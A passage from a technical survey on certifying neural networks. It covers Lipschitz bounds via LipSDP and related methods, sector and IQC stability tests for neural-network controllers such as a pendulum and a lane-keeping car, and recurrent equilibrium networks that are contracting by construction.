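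Larger networks have no such simple rule for c. Setting c = 1.3 gave tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast on MNIST classifiers with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, but looser bounds on large random networks. Syed and Hu therefore try several formulas and values of c and keep the smallest bound, since every bound is valid. Their best formula lowered the bounds for the MNIST classifiers by 3 to 8 percent, for example from 18.79 to 17.32 with 100 neurons per layer. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the bound fell from 74.57 to 67.64. The largest networks in their tables have 100 layers of 160 neurons.

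### First-order solvers and convolutions

Interior-point solvers store and factor large matrices, so they run out of memory on networks much smaller than modern image classifiers. In 2024 Z. Wang and colleagues rewrote LipSDP so that gradient descent can solve it. They essentially minimize ρ plus a penalty proportional to the largest positive eigenvalue of the LipSDP matrix. With a large enough penalty, this problem has the same minimum as the original program. It has no matrix constraints and runs in the software that people use to train networks.

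Gradient descent stops near the optimum with a small positive eigenvalue ε remaining, so its ρ is not yet a proven bound. Let Kₖ be the product of the norms of the first k weight matrices. If the input changes by Δx, the outputs of layer k change by at most Kₖ|Δx|, so adding ε(1 + K₁² + K₂² + …) to ρ gives a valid bound.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues cite this method as the one that scaled to networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs far larger and more detailed than MNIST. A year later, Syed and Hu still called scaling LipSDP to very large networks an open question.

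We can write a convolutional layer, which slides one small filter over an image, as an ordinary weight matrix, but the matrix grows with the number of pixels. Pauli and colleagues describe how to avoid this by treating the filter as a linear system, as in control theory. For example, the filter yₜ = K₀uₜ + K₁uₜ₋₁ combines each pixel with the one before it. Here the position t represents time and the previous pixel is the state. The size of the matrix inequality for this system depends on the size of the filter and the number of channels, not on the size of the image.

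### How tight the bounds are

To judge a bound, we need a lower bound to compare it with. Pauli and colleagues (in the 2024 paper that extended LipSDP to MaxMin) sampled 200,000 inputs for each of their networks and took the largest norm of the derivative matrix that they found. They had trained these networks on MNIST with adversarial examples, to an accuracy above 96 percent. The true constant lies between the sampled value and the SDP bound:

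| Network | Sampled lower bound | SDP bound | Layer product | SDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.46 | 54 s |
| 2 layers, 128 units | 55.44 | 70.87 | 80.02 | 182 s |
| 5 layers, 64 units | 232.21 | 386.81 | 520.73 | 360 s |
| 8 layers, 256 units | 207.08 | 642.07 | 934 | 612 s |
| 18 layers, 128 units | 536.04 | 24,271 | 74,167 | 300 s |

The SDP bound is 8 percent above the sampled value for the smallest network and 45 times as high for the deepest. Part of the gap may come from sampling, since random inputs can easily miss the steepest region of a deep network. But the certified radius must be computed from the upper bound. With a margin of 10, the 18-layer network has a certified radius of 0.0003, whereas a Lipschitz constant equal to the sampled value would give 0.013.

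Constraints designed for ReLU can close some of the gap. In the three-neuron example of Vahedi Noori and colleagues, the complete set of these constraints lowered LipSDP's bound from 1.2528 to 1.1817, compared with a layer product of 2.53. The network is small enough to check by hand where LipSDP loses accuracy. With the last neuron active, the norm of the network's derivative is 1.1804 if only the first of the other two neurons is active, 1.1815 if only the second is, and 1.1817 if both are. Slopes between 0 and 1 cannot give a larger value, because the norm is a convex function of the two slopes and so reaches its maximum where each slope is 0 or 1. The slope restriction alone is therefore enough to justify 1.1817, and the extra 6 percent in LipSDP's bound comes from the S-procedure.

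So far distance has meant Euclidean length, but in many studies of adversarial inputs an attacker can change every pixel by at most δ. For 784 pixels, such a change can have Euclidean length 28δ, so multiplying a Euclidean bound by 28 gives a valid but much less accurate bound. For one output of the 16-unit network, this conversion gives 632.5. Pauli and colleagues put the pixel limits directly into the semidefinite program, as one quadratic inequality per pixel, and obtained 202.8, while sampling found 142.4. The direct bound also gets looser with depth, reaching 9,256 for the 8-layer network with 256 units, where sampling found 1,845.

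### Bounds around one input

A global Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, which may occur far from the input we care about. Suppose the two-neuron network classifies x as "yes" whenever f(x) > 0. At x = 0 the output is 1.02, and since there is only one output, the certified radius is 1.02/L. This radius is 0.51 with the layer product, 1.02 with LipSDP and 1.10 with the exact constant, but f stays positive up to a distance of 1.53. The exact constant underestimates this distance because the slope of 0.93 occurs only near x = ±1.07, and the graph is much flatter elsewhere.

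*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* addresses this objection by computing a bound for a ball of inputs around a chosen centre. At each layer, the chain of M matrices gives a Lipschitz bound from the network's input to each neuron's input. This bound times the radius of the ball limits how far the neuron's input can move from its value at the centre. The activation function usually has a narrower range of slopes over that interval, and the method uses this narrower range for the rest of the chain. A ReLU whose interval lies entirely on one side of zero is linear there. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the derivative at the centre. The computing time still grows only linearly with depth.

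For the two-neuron network and inputs within 0.5 of zero, both neurons have slopes between 0.18 and 0.79, so the bound falls from 1 to 0.61, which is the exact local Lipschitz constant. The certified radius improves much less, from 1.02 to 1.09, because a ball of that radius contains the steep region.

### Comparison with bound propagation

Other verifiers bound the output directly, without a Lipschitz constant. Bound propagation starts from a range of possible inputs and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. In its simplest form, it takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice, so it runs on networks that are far too large for a semidefinite program. If the output range is too wide to prove the claim, branch and bound splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part. It can, for example, divide the input region in two or treat a neuron's active and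 inactive states separately.

On the two-neuron network this works very well. For x between a and b, the smallest possible output is at least

tanh(a + 1) + tanh(1 − b) − 0.5.

For the whole interval from 0 to 1.5, this gives a lower bound of −0.20, which is inconclusive. Halving the interval gives lower bounds of 0.51 on the left half and −0.02 on the right half. Halving the right half gives 0.32 and 0.01. The bounds on all three pieces are positive, and since f(−x) = f(x), the network's output is "yes" everywhere within 1.5 of zero. The best Lipschitz certificate for this network reached 1.09.

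Branch and bound needs a separate proof for each input, and the number of pieces can double with every neuron that has to be split. A Lipschitz bound takes one long computation, after which one evaluation of the network gives the certified radius of any input. It also bounds the network's gain, so a stability proof can use it when the network is part of a feedback loop. Branch and bound is better for certifying the largest possible radius around a few inputs of a trained network. A global Lipschitz bound is more useful when the network needs a guarantee at every input, especially if its designers limit L during training.

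Published experiments rarely run both kinds of method on the same networks. Papers on Lipschitz bounds compare an upper bound with a sampled lower bound, while papers on verifiers usually report the share of test images proved within a time limit. The closest Pauli and colleagues come to such a comparison is an exhaustive search over all the ways in which MaxMin units can swap their inputs, which is branch and bound without pruning. The search gave 22.02 for the network with 16 units and 37.75 for the one with 32. The semidefinite program gave 22.59 and 38.55, both within 3 percent of the search results. For 64 units, which have some four billion swap patterns, the search has no result, while the semidefinite program took 160 seconds.

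## Neural-network controllers in a feedback loop

A Lipschitz bound on a controller limits how hard it pushes but gives no information about the direction. If a machine is unstable on its own, such a bound cannot prove that the controller stabilizes it. Sector bounds do capture direction, but the global sector of tanh is too wide for this purpose. Take the loop

x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x),

where the state grows by 20 percent per step if the controller is off. The sector from 0 to 1 contains the gain 0, which is a controller that does nothing, so no test based on that sector can certify the loop.

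The loop is not globally stable either. The controller's push never exceeds 1 in magnitude, but the growth term 0.2x does once |x| is above about 5, and the state then grows without bound. From any starting state between about −5 and 5, the state returns to 0. This interval is the loop's region of attraction, the set of starting states from which a system returns to its equilibrium. Every real actuator has a maximum force, so an unstable linear machine can never be guaranteed stable from all starting states, and a stability test is more useful the more of the region of attraction it can prove.

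### Closing the loop

Control engineers call the machine under control the plant. Yin and colleagues begin with a linear plant in discrete time, x⁺ = Ax + Bu, whose command u is the output of a feedforward network that receives the state x. We write the network in its stacked form and measure every signal from its equilibrium value, which removes the biases. With two hidden layers the loop is

x̃⁺ = Ax̃ + BW³w̃²,  ṽ¹ = W¹x̃,  ṽ² = W²w̃¹.

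This is a Lur'e system, except that the second layer's inputs depend on the first layer's outputs and not directly on the state. The basic stability test still applies if each neuron's input is written as a linear function of both x̃ and w̃.

### From first-layer bounds to a certified ellipsoid

Local sector bounds hold only while the neurons' inputs stay within a certain range. The method therefore assumes a range, uses it to prove stability, and then checks that the proof guarantees the inputs stay within it.

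The assumption concerns only the first layer. Suppose the input of each first-layer neuron i stays within dᵢ of its equilibrium value. Since tanh is increasing, the ends of this range give the range of the neuron's output. If output j lies within rⱼ of some centre cⱼ, a neuron in the next layer with weights yⱼ and bias b receives an input within

Σ|yⱼ|rⱼ of Σyⱼcⱼ + b.

Repeating these two steps through the network gives every neuron a range, and each range gives an offset sector from αᵢ to βᵢ around the equilibrium. This is the simplest form of bound propagation, and it treats the outputs of a layer as if they could vary independently. If two first-layer neurons both compute tanh(x) and a second-layer neuron subtracts one from the other, its input is always 0, but for |x| ≤ 1 the intervals allow any value from −1.52 to 1.52.

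Next, a solver looks for a positive definite P and weights λᵢ ≥ 0 with which V = x̃ᵀPx̃ satisfies

V(x̃⁺) − V(x̃) + 2Σλᵢ(w̃ᵢ − αᵢṽᵢ)(βᵢṽᵢ − w̃ᵢ) < 0

for all x̃ and w̃ that are not both zero. As long as the sectors hold, V falls at every step.

It remains to check the assumed range. The candidate region is the ellipsoid x̃ᵀPx̃ ≤ 1. If Wᵢ is the row of first-layer weights for neuron i, the largest value of Wᵢx̃ on this ellipsoid is the square root of WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ. The ellipsoid therefore respects the assumption if

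WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ dᵢ²

for every first-layer neuron. This condition is equivalent to a linear matrix inequality in P, so the solver can impose it together with the first one. Among all solutions it picks the P with the smallest trace, which tends to make the ellipsoid large.

The argument avoids circularity by using induction over time steps. If the state is in the ellipsoid, the first layer stays within its bounds, so all the sector conditions hold at that step. V then decreases, so the next state is also in the ellipsoid. Every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid therefore stays there and converges to the equilibrium.

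For x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x), the bound |x| ≤ d = 4.9 gives a sector from 0.204 to 1. The controller then acts like a gain between these values, so each step multiplies x by a factor between 0.2 and 0.996. The method certifies every initial state with |x| ≤ 4.9, which is almost the whole region of attraction. Interval propagation and the S-procedure both lose accuracy in larger loops, but with one state and one neuron there are no intervals to propagate and the S-procedure loses no accuracy.

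### Tight sectors or a large region

The choice of the bounds dᵢ involves a trade-off. For fixed sectors, multiplying P and all the weights λᵢ by the same positive number preserves the stability inequality, so only the containment condition limits the size of the ellipsoid. If the shape stayed the same, doubling the bounds would double the ellipsoid's width in every direction.

But wider bounds also widen the sectors, so fewer shapes of P satisfy the stability inequality. The remaining shapes may fit badly between the first-layer bounds, and beyond some width no P works. Yin and colleagues give all first-layer neurons the same bound, solve a semidefinite program for each of a series of values, and keep the value that gives the largest ellipsoid.

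### The pendulum

Their first experiment keeps a pendulum upright. The rod is 0.5 m long with a mass of 0.15 kg, and a motor at the pivot supplies at most 0.7 Nm. The equation of motion is

ml²θ'' = mgl sin θ − 0.5θ' + sat(u),

where θ is the angle from upright and sat cuts the command u off at ±0.7. Gravity exerts up to 0.74 Nm, so beyond about 72 degrees the motor cannot lift the rod from rest. The controller has two layers of 32 tanh neurons, without biases, and learned by reinforcement learning on a model with time steps of 0.02 seconds.

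The plant is nonlinear, but writing sin θ as θ − q, where q = θ − sin θ, leaves a linear plant and one more static nonlinearity in the loop. For angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees), q lies in the sector from 0 to 0.087 and has slopes from 0 to 0.255. The saturation is a third kind of nonlinearity, and it lies in the sector from 0.7/ū to 1 if interval propagation shows that the command never exceeds some ū above 0.7.

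All three kinds go into the same matrix inequality, and the resulting ellipse must stay within both the angle limit and the first-layer input bound of 0.1. With inputs this small, the first layer is almost linear, since tanh(v)/v stays above 0.996. The test succeeds and certifies an ellipse of starting angles and speeds. All the angles in it are within 42 degrees of upright, so the certificate doesn't cover any larger angles from which the controller also recovers.

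### Uncertain plants and the lane-keeping car

An uncertain part of the plant goes in the nonlinear block of the linear fractional transformation with the activation functions, as the carriage's uncertain spring did. The linear block sends a signal p to the uncertain part and receives a signal q back. An IQC relates p and q, and the test adds it to the inequality for V. Any filter in the IQC starts with its state at zero, so the certified starting set is the slice of the ellipsoid where the filter's state is zero.

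The second experiment of Yin and colleagues uses this for a car that travels at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h. Its four states are the distance from the lane edge, the heading error and the rates of change of both. A network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons sets the steering angle, up to 30 degrees. The angle that reaches the wheels is the command plus an error q, the output of an unknown linear system with gain at most 0.1. If p is the saturated command, such a system satisfies

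Σ(0.01p_t² − q_t²) ≥ 0, summed from t = 0 to any T,

because the error can never have more than 1 percent of the command's energy. This is a hard IQC without a filter.

Yin and colleagues ran the test with local sectors alone and again with the off-by-one constraint, which relates each neuron's values at consecutive time steps:

| | Local sectors | With off-by-one constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of P | 4.4 | 2.9 |
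| Determinant of P⁻¹ | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest first-layer bound that works | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, not to the determinant itself as they describe, so the off-by-one constraint makes the certified region about 1.9 times as large, not 3.4 times.

In the last row, a bound of 0.67 gives first-layer sectors from 0.87 to 1, so the first test already fails if these neurons can lose slightly more than 13 percent of their gain. With the off-by-one constraint, the test still works when they can lose 37 percent, but P is again larger.

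### What the certificate assumes

The proofs apply to a mathematical model, so they hold for the real machine only if the model's assumptions do. The plant matrices must be accurate, apart from errors covered by the uncertain part of the model. The model uses time steps of 0.02 seconds, so the certificate does not cover the motion between steps. The controller must also measure all the states without error. If it measures only some linear combinations Cx of the states, the same test works with W¹C in place of W¹.

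The uncertainty class can leave out ordinary faults. For example, if the steering responds one time step (0.02 seconds) late, the error is q_t = p_{t−1} − p_t. When the command alternates in sign from step to step, this error is twice as large as the command, so its gain is 2. This is far above the limit of 0.1, so the certificate does not cover the delay.

The guarantee also holds only if the car starts inside the ellipsoid and no other disturbance acts on it. The network learned to drive on curved roads, but the analysis sets the curvature to zero, so it covers only straight roads. A gust of wind could push the car out of the ellipsoid, where the guarantee no longer applies. Modeling the disturbance with a bound on its size can extend the guarantee to such cases, but it makes the test more demanding.

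Uncertainty in the actuator can shrink the region of safe starting states. Suppose the actuator in x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x) delivers between 90 and 110 percent of the command. At 90 percent, the state grows without bound when 0.2|x| exceeds 0.9, so the region that is safe for every setting shrinks from about |x| < 5 to about |x| < 4.5.

### One sector for the whole network

The tests so far use a sector for every neuron, and their cost grows quickly with the number of neurons. A cruder description puts the entire network in a single sector. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024), in *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*, do this for networks without biases. If the activation functions lie in the sector from 0 to 1 and the input y has no negative entries, the output lies between −Γy and Γy, where

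Γ = |W^{q+1}| ··· |W²||W¹|

and |W| replaces each weight by its absolute value. Computing Γ takes one pass of matrix multiplications.

Such a sector is useful because Aizerman's conjecture, false in general, holds for positive systems. Take the continuous-time loop x' = Ax + Bφ(Cx), where B and C have no negative entries and φ lies between Σ₁y and Σ₂y for every y ≥ 0. Two conditions suffice for exponential stability from every nonnegative starting state:

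- A + BΣ₁C is a Metzler matrix, meaning that no entry off its diagonal is negative. This keeps the states from becoming negative.
- All eigenvalues of M = A + BΣ₂C have negative real parts.

The proof uses a linear Lyapunov function. Since x, B and C are nonnegative, Bφ(Cx) is at most BΣ₂Cx in every entry, so x' ≤ Mx. Because M is a stable Metzler matrix, there is a vector c with positive entries for which every entry of cᵀM is negative. V = cᵀx therefore decreases whenever x is not zero. The counterexamples to Aizerman's conjecture cannot occur here because they need states that change sign.

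Montazeri Hedesh and Siami certify an example loop made up of a two-state plant and a tanh network with hidden layers of 10, 15 and 15 neurons. With their bound Γ = (2.75, 1.47), M has eigenvalues −0.42 and −6.74, so the loop passes the test. The eigenvalues printed in the paper, −1.70 and −6.69, do not match this bound. For a smaller network, computing the bounds took 25 microseconds, while the method of Yin and colleagues took 0.68 seconds.

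The test is fast, but it cannot prove that a network stabilizes an unstable plant. The sector runs from −Γ to Γ, so it contains the zero controller, and the loop can pass only if the plant is stable with the controller switched off. When the plant is stable, the test can prove that the network does not destabilize it.

Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025), in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, remove this limit by restricting the range of y. They propagate intervals and linear bounds through the layers together, which gives a sector that need not contain zero. Their example is the unstable plant with

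A = rows (−7, 5) and (6, 1), B = (1, 2), y = x₁ + x₂.

The controller's gain must lie between −3, below which the loop stops being positive, and −1.276, above which the loop becomes unstable. The network's gain weakens as its neurons saturate, but stays inside this interval for y up to 12.2.

A trajectory could start within that range and leave it before converging, but the Lyapunov function limits how much y can grow. In the example, the smaller weight in c is 0.42 times the larger, so y never exceeds 1/0.42 times its starting value. Every trajectory that starts from a nonnegative state with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.42 · 12.2 ≈ 5.1 therefore converges. The published lemma states this bound for any output y = Cx, but the argument works only if C weights all the states equally, as it does here. Otherwise the bound needs an extra factor that depends on C.

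Their other method gives a larger region, the ellipse xᵀPx ≤ 32. It evaluates the rate of change of V only at sampled points on the boundary, so it could miss a violation between them and is not a proof. Both regions look larger than the ellipse from the method of Yin and colleagues, but that ellipse also covers states with negative entries, which the theorem for positive systems does not.

Positivity also gives a short formula for robustness. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback*, let the plant matrix be A + DδE, where D and E have no negative entries and show where the error δ enters. If the loop stays positive, it is stable for every δ smaller than

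1 / ‖EM⁻¹D‖.

In the 2024 example, the coefficient −5 in the first state's own equation can therefore rise by up to 0.80. The formula requires M to be stable, but M is unstable in the paper's own network example. With the printed matrices and the stated upper bound of 0.91, M is a Metzler matrix whose rows all have positive sums, so it has a positive eigenvalue. The formula therefore does not support the reported margin of 2.04 for that loop.

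### Checking the loop with a verifier

If a plant's equations are known exactly, bound propagation with branch and bound can evaluate them over small boxes of states, without quadratic constraints. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses the verifier α,β-CROWN in this way and keeps quadratic constraints for the unknown part of the plant.

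The certificate is again a function V and a level ρ. For every state with V(x) ≤ ρ, every allowed disturbance and every allowed output of the uncertain part, the verifier must prove that the next state also satisfies V ≤ ρ and that V rises by no more than a stated amount. To prove stability, that amount is zero. To bound the effect of a disturbance d on an output e, it is γ²|d|² − |e|², and summing this bound over the steps shows that the loop's gain from d to e is at most γ.

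The verifier can handle any formula built from standard network operations, so V no longer has to be quadratic. Junnarkar and colleagues multiply xᵀPx by a factor that a small network computes. This factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5, or between 0.75 and 1.25 in one experiment, so V is positive away from the equilibrium whatever the network's weights.

Training adjusts the controller and V together. A gradient search looks for states at which one of the two statements fails, and training then reduces the violations. An additional penalty expands the certified region to include states just outside it. When the search finds no more violations, simulations show how far the region of states can grow. Neither the search nor the simulations are a proof, so the verifier then checks the trained controller and finds the largest level ρ for which it can prove both statements.

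The test case is a pendulum with the same mass and length as before, less friction and a torque limit of 0.75 Nm. The controller is a recurrent network with two states and eight ReLUs. In one experiment, a disturbance of up to 0.075 Nm acts on the motor. In the other, the motor's torque is uncertain by up to 25 percent. The table gives the certified area in the plane of angle and speed, in rad²/s, and the total computing time:

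| | Area with disturbance | Time | Area with uncertain motor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| Verifier, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Verifier, V trained | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Verifier, V and controller trained | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The first two rows use the same controller and the same V, so the quadratic constraints alone account for the factor of 51 in the first experiment. But this factor overstates the weakness of matrix inequalities in general, because the baseline searches only for the level ρ and the sector widths. Its V was fixed in advance by a design procedure that ignored the torque limit. The method of Yin and colleagues searches for the best V and would probably certify more.

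The verifier proves only strict inequalities, and at the equilibrium both sides are equal, so the check leaves out a ball around the origin with a radius of about 0.03. A separate argument has to cover the motion there. Branch and bound divides up the whole set of states, disturbances and uncertain signals, which has five dimensions here, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially as dimensions are added.

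The uncertainty class also differs. Here the torque error at every instant must be at most 25 percent of the torque at that instant. An actuator with its own dynamics can violate this limit, because its error may persist after the command returns to zero. The linear uncertainty in the car experiment is of this kind. Junnarkar and colleagues leave to future work the extension to IQCs, which would cover such uncertainty.

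### Networks inside the plant model

In some loops the network belongs to the plant. Engineers fit neural networks to data from a machine whose equations they don't know, and then need a controller for the fitted model. Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, treat models of the form

z⁺ = A₀z + B₀u + (products of entries of z and u) + φ(u) + Ψ(u)z,

where φ and Ψ are trained networks. A model is bilinear if it contains products of state and input, and here the outputs of Ψ also multiply the state.

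An LFT with fixed weights cannot represent products of signals, which is also the difficulty with attention. Shah and Cortés handle these products by choosing a bounded region for z in advance. Within that region, they can treat zᵢ as a bounded gain on the signal s that it multiplies. They place these gains in the uncertain block with the activation functions and describe both with quadratic constraints. The controller measures z, so it can use the current gains.

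Here, solving the matrix inequalities gives both the controller and the proof of stability. The control law contains copies of the model's networks, so the controller has to solve an implicit equation at each step. If the inequalities have a solution, this equation always has exactly one solution, the equilibrium is exponentially stable, and an ellipsoid inside the chosen region is a certified part of its region of attraction.

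The example has four states, two inputs and two networks, each with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs. The networks approximate e^{u₁} − 1 and u₂³/(1 + u₂²). The chosen region is a ball of radius 0.08 around the equilibrium, so the guarantee covers only small deviations. The proof also applies only to the model containing the networks and does not account for any difference between the networks and the true functions.

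The main obstacle is the size of the uncertain block. If Ψ uses k neurons for each of the l states, the products alone contribute l²k signals to the block, or 320 for four states with 20 neurons each. Shah and Cortés suggest pruning the networks or using solvers that exploit the structure of the problem. The inequalities may also have no solution even when a stabilizing controller exists.

### Plants with infinitely many states

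The temperature along a rod has a value at every point, so no finite list of numbers describes it. Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction-Diffusion PDEs*, extend the ellipsoid method to such a plant. In their equation,

∂z/∂t = ∂/∂x(p(x) ∂z/∂x) + qz,

z is the deviation from the desired temperature at position x between 0 and 1. The first term spreads heat along the rod, and the second is a reaction that amplifies deviations if q is positive. One end is insulated, and the controller sets the temperature at the other.

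The solution is a sum of fixed wave shapes, or modes, whose amplitudes zₙ change with time according to

zₙ' = (q − λₙ)zₙ + βₙu.

The λₙ grow without limit, so only finitely many modes are unstable. With p = 1, the λₙ are 2.5, 22.2, 61.7 and so on. If q = 10, the first mode grows at the rate 7.5 and all the others decay by themselves.

A feedforward network controls the unstable modes and a few stable ones. It was trained to imitate a model predictive controller, which solves an optimization problem for every new command. For these modes, the certificate combines a quadratic Lyapunov function with local constraints on the activation functions, much as it does for the pendulum.

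The proof must also cover the unretained modes, because the command excites them too, an effect control engineers call spillover. Its strength βₙ can grow as fast as the square root of λₙ, so the finest modes can be excited most strongly, though they also decay fastest. Biazetto and colleagues add a weighted sum of the squares of the amplitudes of all the unretained modes to V, with weights that allow for the growth of βₙ. They then use further matrix inequalities to prove that the whole rod is locally exponentially stable. They measure deviations in a norm that gives fine ripples less weight than the ordinary mean square does.

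Because the training problem isn't convex, successful training provides no guarantee, so Biazetto and colleagues fix the network after training and solve all the inequalities again for its exact weights. In their simulations of an unstable rod, the certified network behaved much like the predictive controller and computed its commands about a thousand times faster. The certificate relies on known functions p and q in one space dimension, and it guarantees convergence only for starting profiles close enough to the desired one.

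## Networks built to satisfy the conditions

A trained network that fails a test for stability or sensitivity may be unsafe, or the test may be too conservative. Retraining may produce another network that fails in the same way. Designers can instead restrict training to networks that pass the test. Every network that training can produce then has a proof of the tested property, but the restriction may exclude more accurate networks.

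### Choosing weights and multipliers together

When a solver tests a trained network, the weights in the matrix inequality are fixed and the unknown multipliers enter linearly. During training the weights are also unknown, so the inequality contains products of unknowns, such as TW¹ in the LipSDP inequality, and is no longer linear.

A network with one neuron, f(x) = bφ(ax), already has this problem. For slopes from 0 to 1, LipSDP proves that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if some multiplier t > 0 satisfies

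t²a² + b² ≤ 2t.

For a fixed t, the permitted pairs (a, b) fill an ellipse, which is convex, but the ellipses for all t together fill the nonconvex region |ab| ≤ 1. For example, the ellipse for t = 0.01 contains (10, 0.1), and the one for t = 100 contains (0.1, 10). Their midpoint, (5.05, 5.05), gives a slope of up to 25.5, so no ellipse contains it.

In 2020, Pauli and colleagues dealt with this by fixing the multiplier T, which confines the search to one such convex set. They take T from a LipSDP run on a network trained in the usual way. They then keep two copies of the weights and alternate between them:

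1. Gradient descent adjusts the first copy to reduce the training error plus a penalty for its distance from the second copy.
2. A semidefinite program moves the second copy close to the first while keeping it within the matrix inequality.
3. A correction term grows with the remaining gap and pushes the copies together in the next round.

This scheme is the alternating direction method of multipliers. The semidefinite program can either lower the Lipschitz bound as far as the data allow or hold it at a chosen value. If the bound is held at a chosen value, the second copy satisfies it at every stage, even if training stops early.

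For the MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, a network with 50 tanh neurons gave these results:

| Training | Test accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| With a penalty on squared weights | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| With the matrix inequality | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

The bound fell by a factor of 11, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The certified radius also depends on the margins, which probably shrank too, since the training loss rose from 0.09 to 0.20. The smaller bound therefore does not by itself make the network 11 times as robust. Training took 45 times as long, even with only 50 neurons, and the semidefinite program slows quickly as the weight matrices grow.

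### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay and colleagues removed the semidefinite program from training altogether. Their recurrent equilibrium network (REN) is a Lur'e system with an input u, an output y and an implicit layer:

x⁺ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u + b_x

v = C₁x + D₁₁w + D₁₂u + b_v,  w = φ(v)

y = C₂x + D₂₁w + D₂₂u + b_y.

The word "equilibrium" refers to the neuron outputs w, which solve an equation at every time step. The state x need not be at rest.

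For slopes from 0 to 1, the network is contracting if some positive definite P and positive diagonal Λ make this matrix positive definite:

| | Δx | Δw |
|---|---|---|
| Δx | P − AᵀPA | −C₁ᵀΛ − AᵀPB₁ |
| Δw | −ΛC₁ − B₁ᵀPA | 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ − B₁ᵀPB₁ |

This is the contraction test for a Lur'e system with the implicit layer added. The lower right block also makes the layer well-posed.

A larger matrix inequality also limits how the output responds to the input. It proves that any two trajectories satisfy

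Σ (ΔyᵀQΔy + 2ΔuᵀSΔy + ΔuᵀRΔu) ≥ −d, summed from t = 0 to any T,

where the designer chooses Q, S and R, and d depends only on the two starting states. With Q = −I/γ, S = 0 and R = γI, this is a Lipschitz bound of γ on whole signals. With Q = 0, S = I and R = 0, it is an incremental form of passivity, a property that roboticists use to keep a robot stable when it touches its surroundings.

### From free numbers to weights

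The contraction matrix contains products such as AᵀPA and ΛC₁. Revay and colleagues first remove them by a change of unknowns. They multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix E and the neuron equation by Λ, and work with

F = EA, G = EB₁, J = ΛC₁, Z = ΛD₁₁.

The network is then contracting if the following matrix H, which has a further unknown P̄, is positive definite:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
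| E + Eᵀ − P̄ | −Jᵀ | Fᵀ |
| −J | 2Λ − Z − Zᵀ | Gᵀ |
| F | G | P̄ |

Every entry is linear in the unknowns, so the permitted set is convex. Every network that passes the original test still qualifies after the change of unknowns, because setting E = P̄ = P recovers the original condition.

A convex set still leaves a constraint that training has to respect. The second step removes it by building H first and the network afterwards. For any matrix X, the product XᵀX has no negative eigenvalue, so XᵀX + εI is positive definite for every ε > 0. With n states and q neurons, the construction runs as follows:

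1. Take any square matrix X with 2n + q rows and compute H = XᵀX + εI for a small ε.
2. Cut H into blocks of sizes n, q and n, and read off F = H₃₁, G = H₃₂, P̄ = H₃₃ and J = −H₂₁.
3. Set E = ½(H₁₁ + P̄ + Y − Yᵀ) for any square matrix Y. Then E + Eᵀ − P̄ equals H₁₁, as required.
4. Take half the diagonal of H₂₂ as Λ, and the entries below the diagonal, with their signs reversed, as Z.
5. Compute A = E⁻¹F, B₁ = E⁻¹G, C₁ = Λ⁻¹J and D₁₁ = Λ⁻¹Z.

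Step 4 makes D₁₁ strictly lower triangular, and Revay and colleagues call such a network acyclic. A slightly different step 4 gives a full D₁₁. The remaining weights and the biases do not affect contraction, so they can take any values.

For one state and one neuron, X is a 3 by 3 matrix. Suppose its rows are (1, −1, 1), (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, 1). Leaving out the tiny ε, H has the rows (2, −1, 2), (−1, 2, −2) and (2, −2, 3). Reading off the blocks gives F = 2, G = −2, P̄ = 3, J = 1, E = 2.5 and Λ = 1. Without inputs and biases, the network is

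x⁺ = 0.8x − 0.8φ(x),

which multiplies the distance between two states by at most 0.8 at each step. Any other nine numbers in X would also give a contracting network. Many choices give the same one, since multiplying X by a constant changes nothing except the relative size of ε.

Revay and colleagues call this a direct parameterization. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts X, Y and the free weights, and the network is contracting after every step. Training can still stop at a poor local optimum, as with any neural network, but the stability proof still holds.

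To enforce a Lipschitz bound γ, the construction first chooses a D₂₂ with norm below γ and then adds terms to H that depend on the output weights. Every contracting REN has a finite Lipschitz bound even without these steps, but that bound may be large.

The construction also makes it easy to generate random contracting networks, by filling X with random numbers. If a designer keeps the random dynamics fixed and trains only the output weights, fitting the network to data is a least-squares problem. These models are called echo state networks.

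### What the class contains

Setting some of a REN's weights to zero gives many familiar models. Without neurons, a REN can be any stable linear system, and without a state, it can be any deep feedforward network. Setting D₁₁ = 0 gives a recurrent network with one hidden layer. Revay and Manchester had studied this class earlier, and it includes several older families of contracting recurrent networks.

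Engineers often model a machine as a linear system followed by a static curve (a Wiener model) or a static curve followed by a linear system (a Hammerstein model). RENs can approximate both, since the implicit layer can approximate any continuous curve. But the contraction proof uses one quadratic distance |x|_P and diagonal multipliers, so the class leaves out systems that contract only in some other sense. Prescribing a Lipschitz bound γ excludes more, including every network whose Lipschitz constant is below γ but whose LMI bound is above it.

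### Predicting the vibrations of an aircraft

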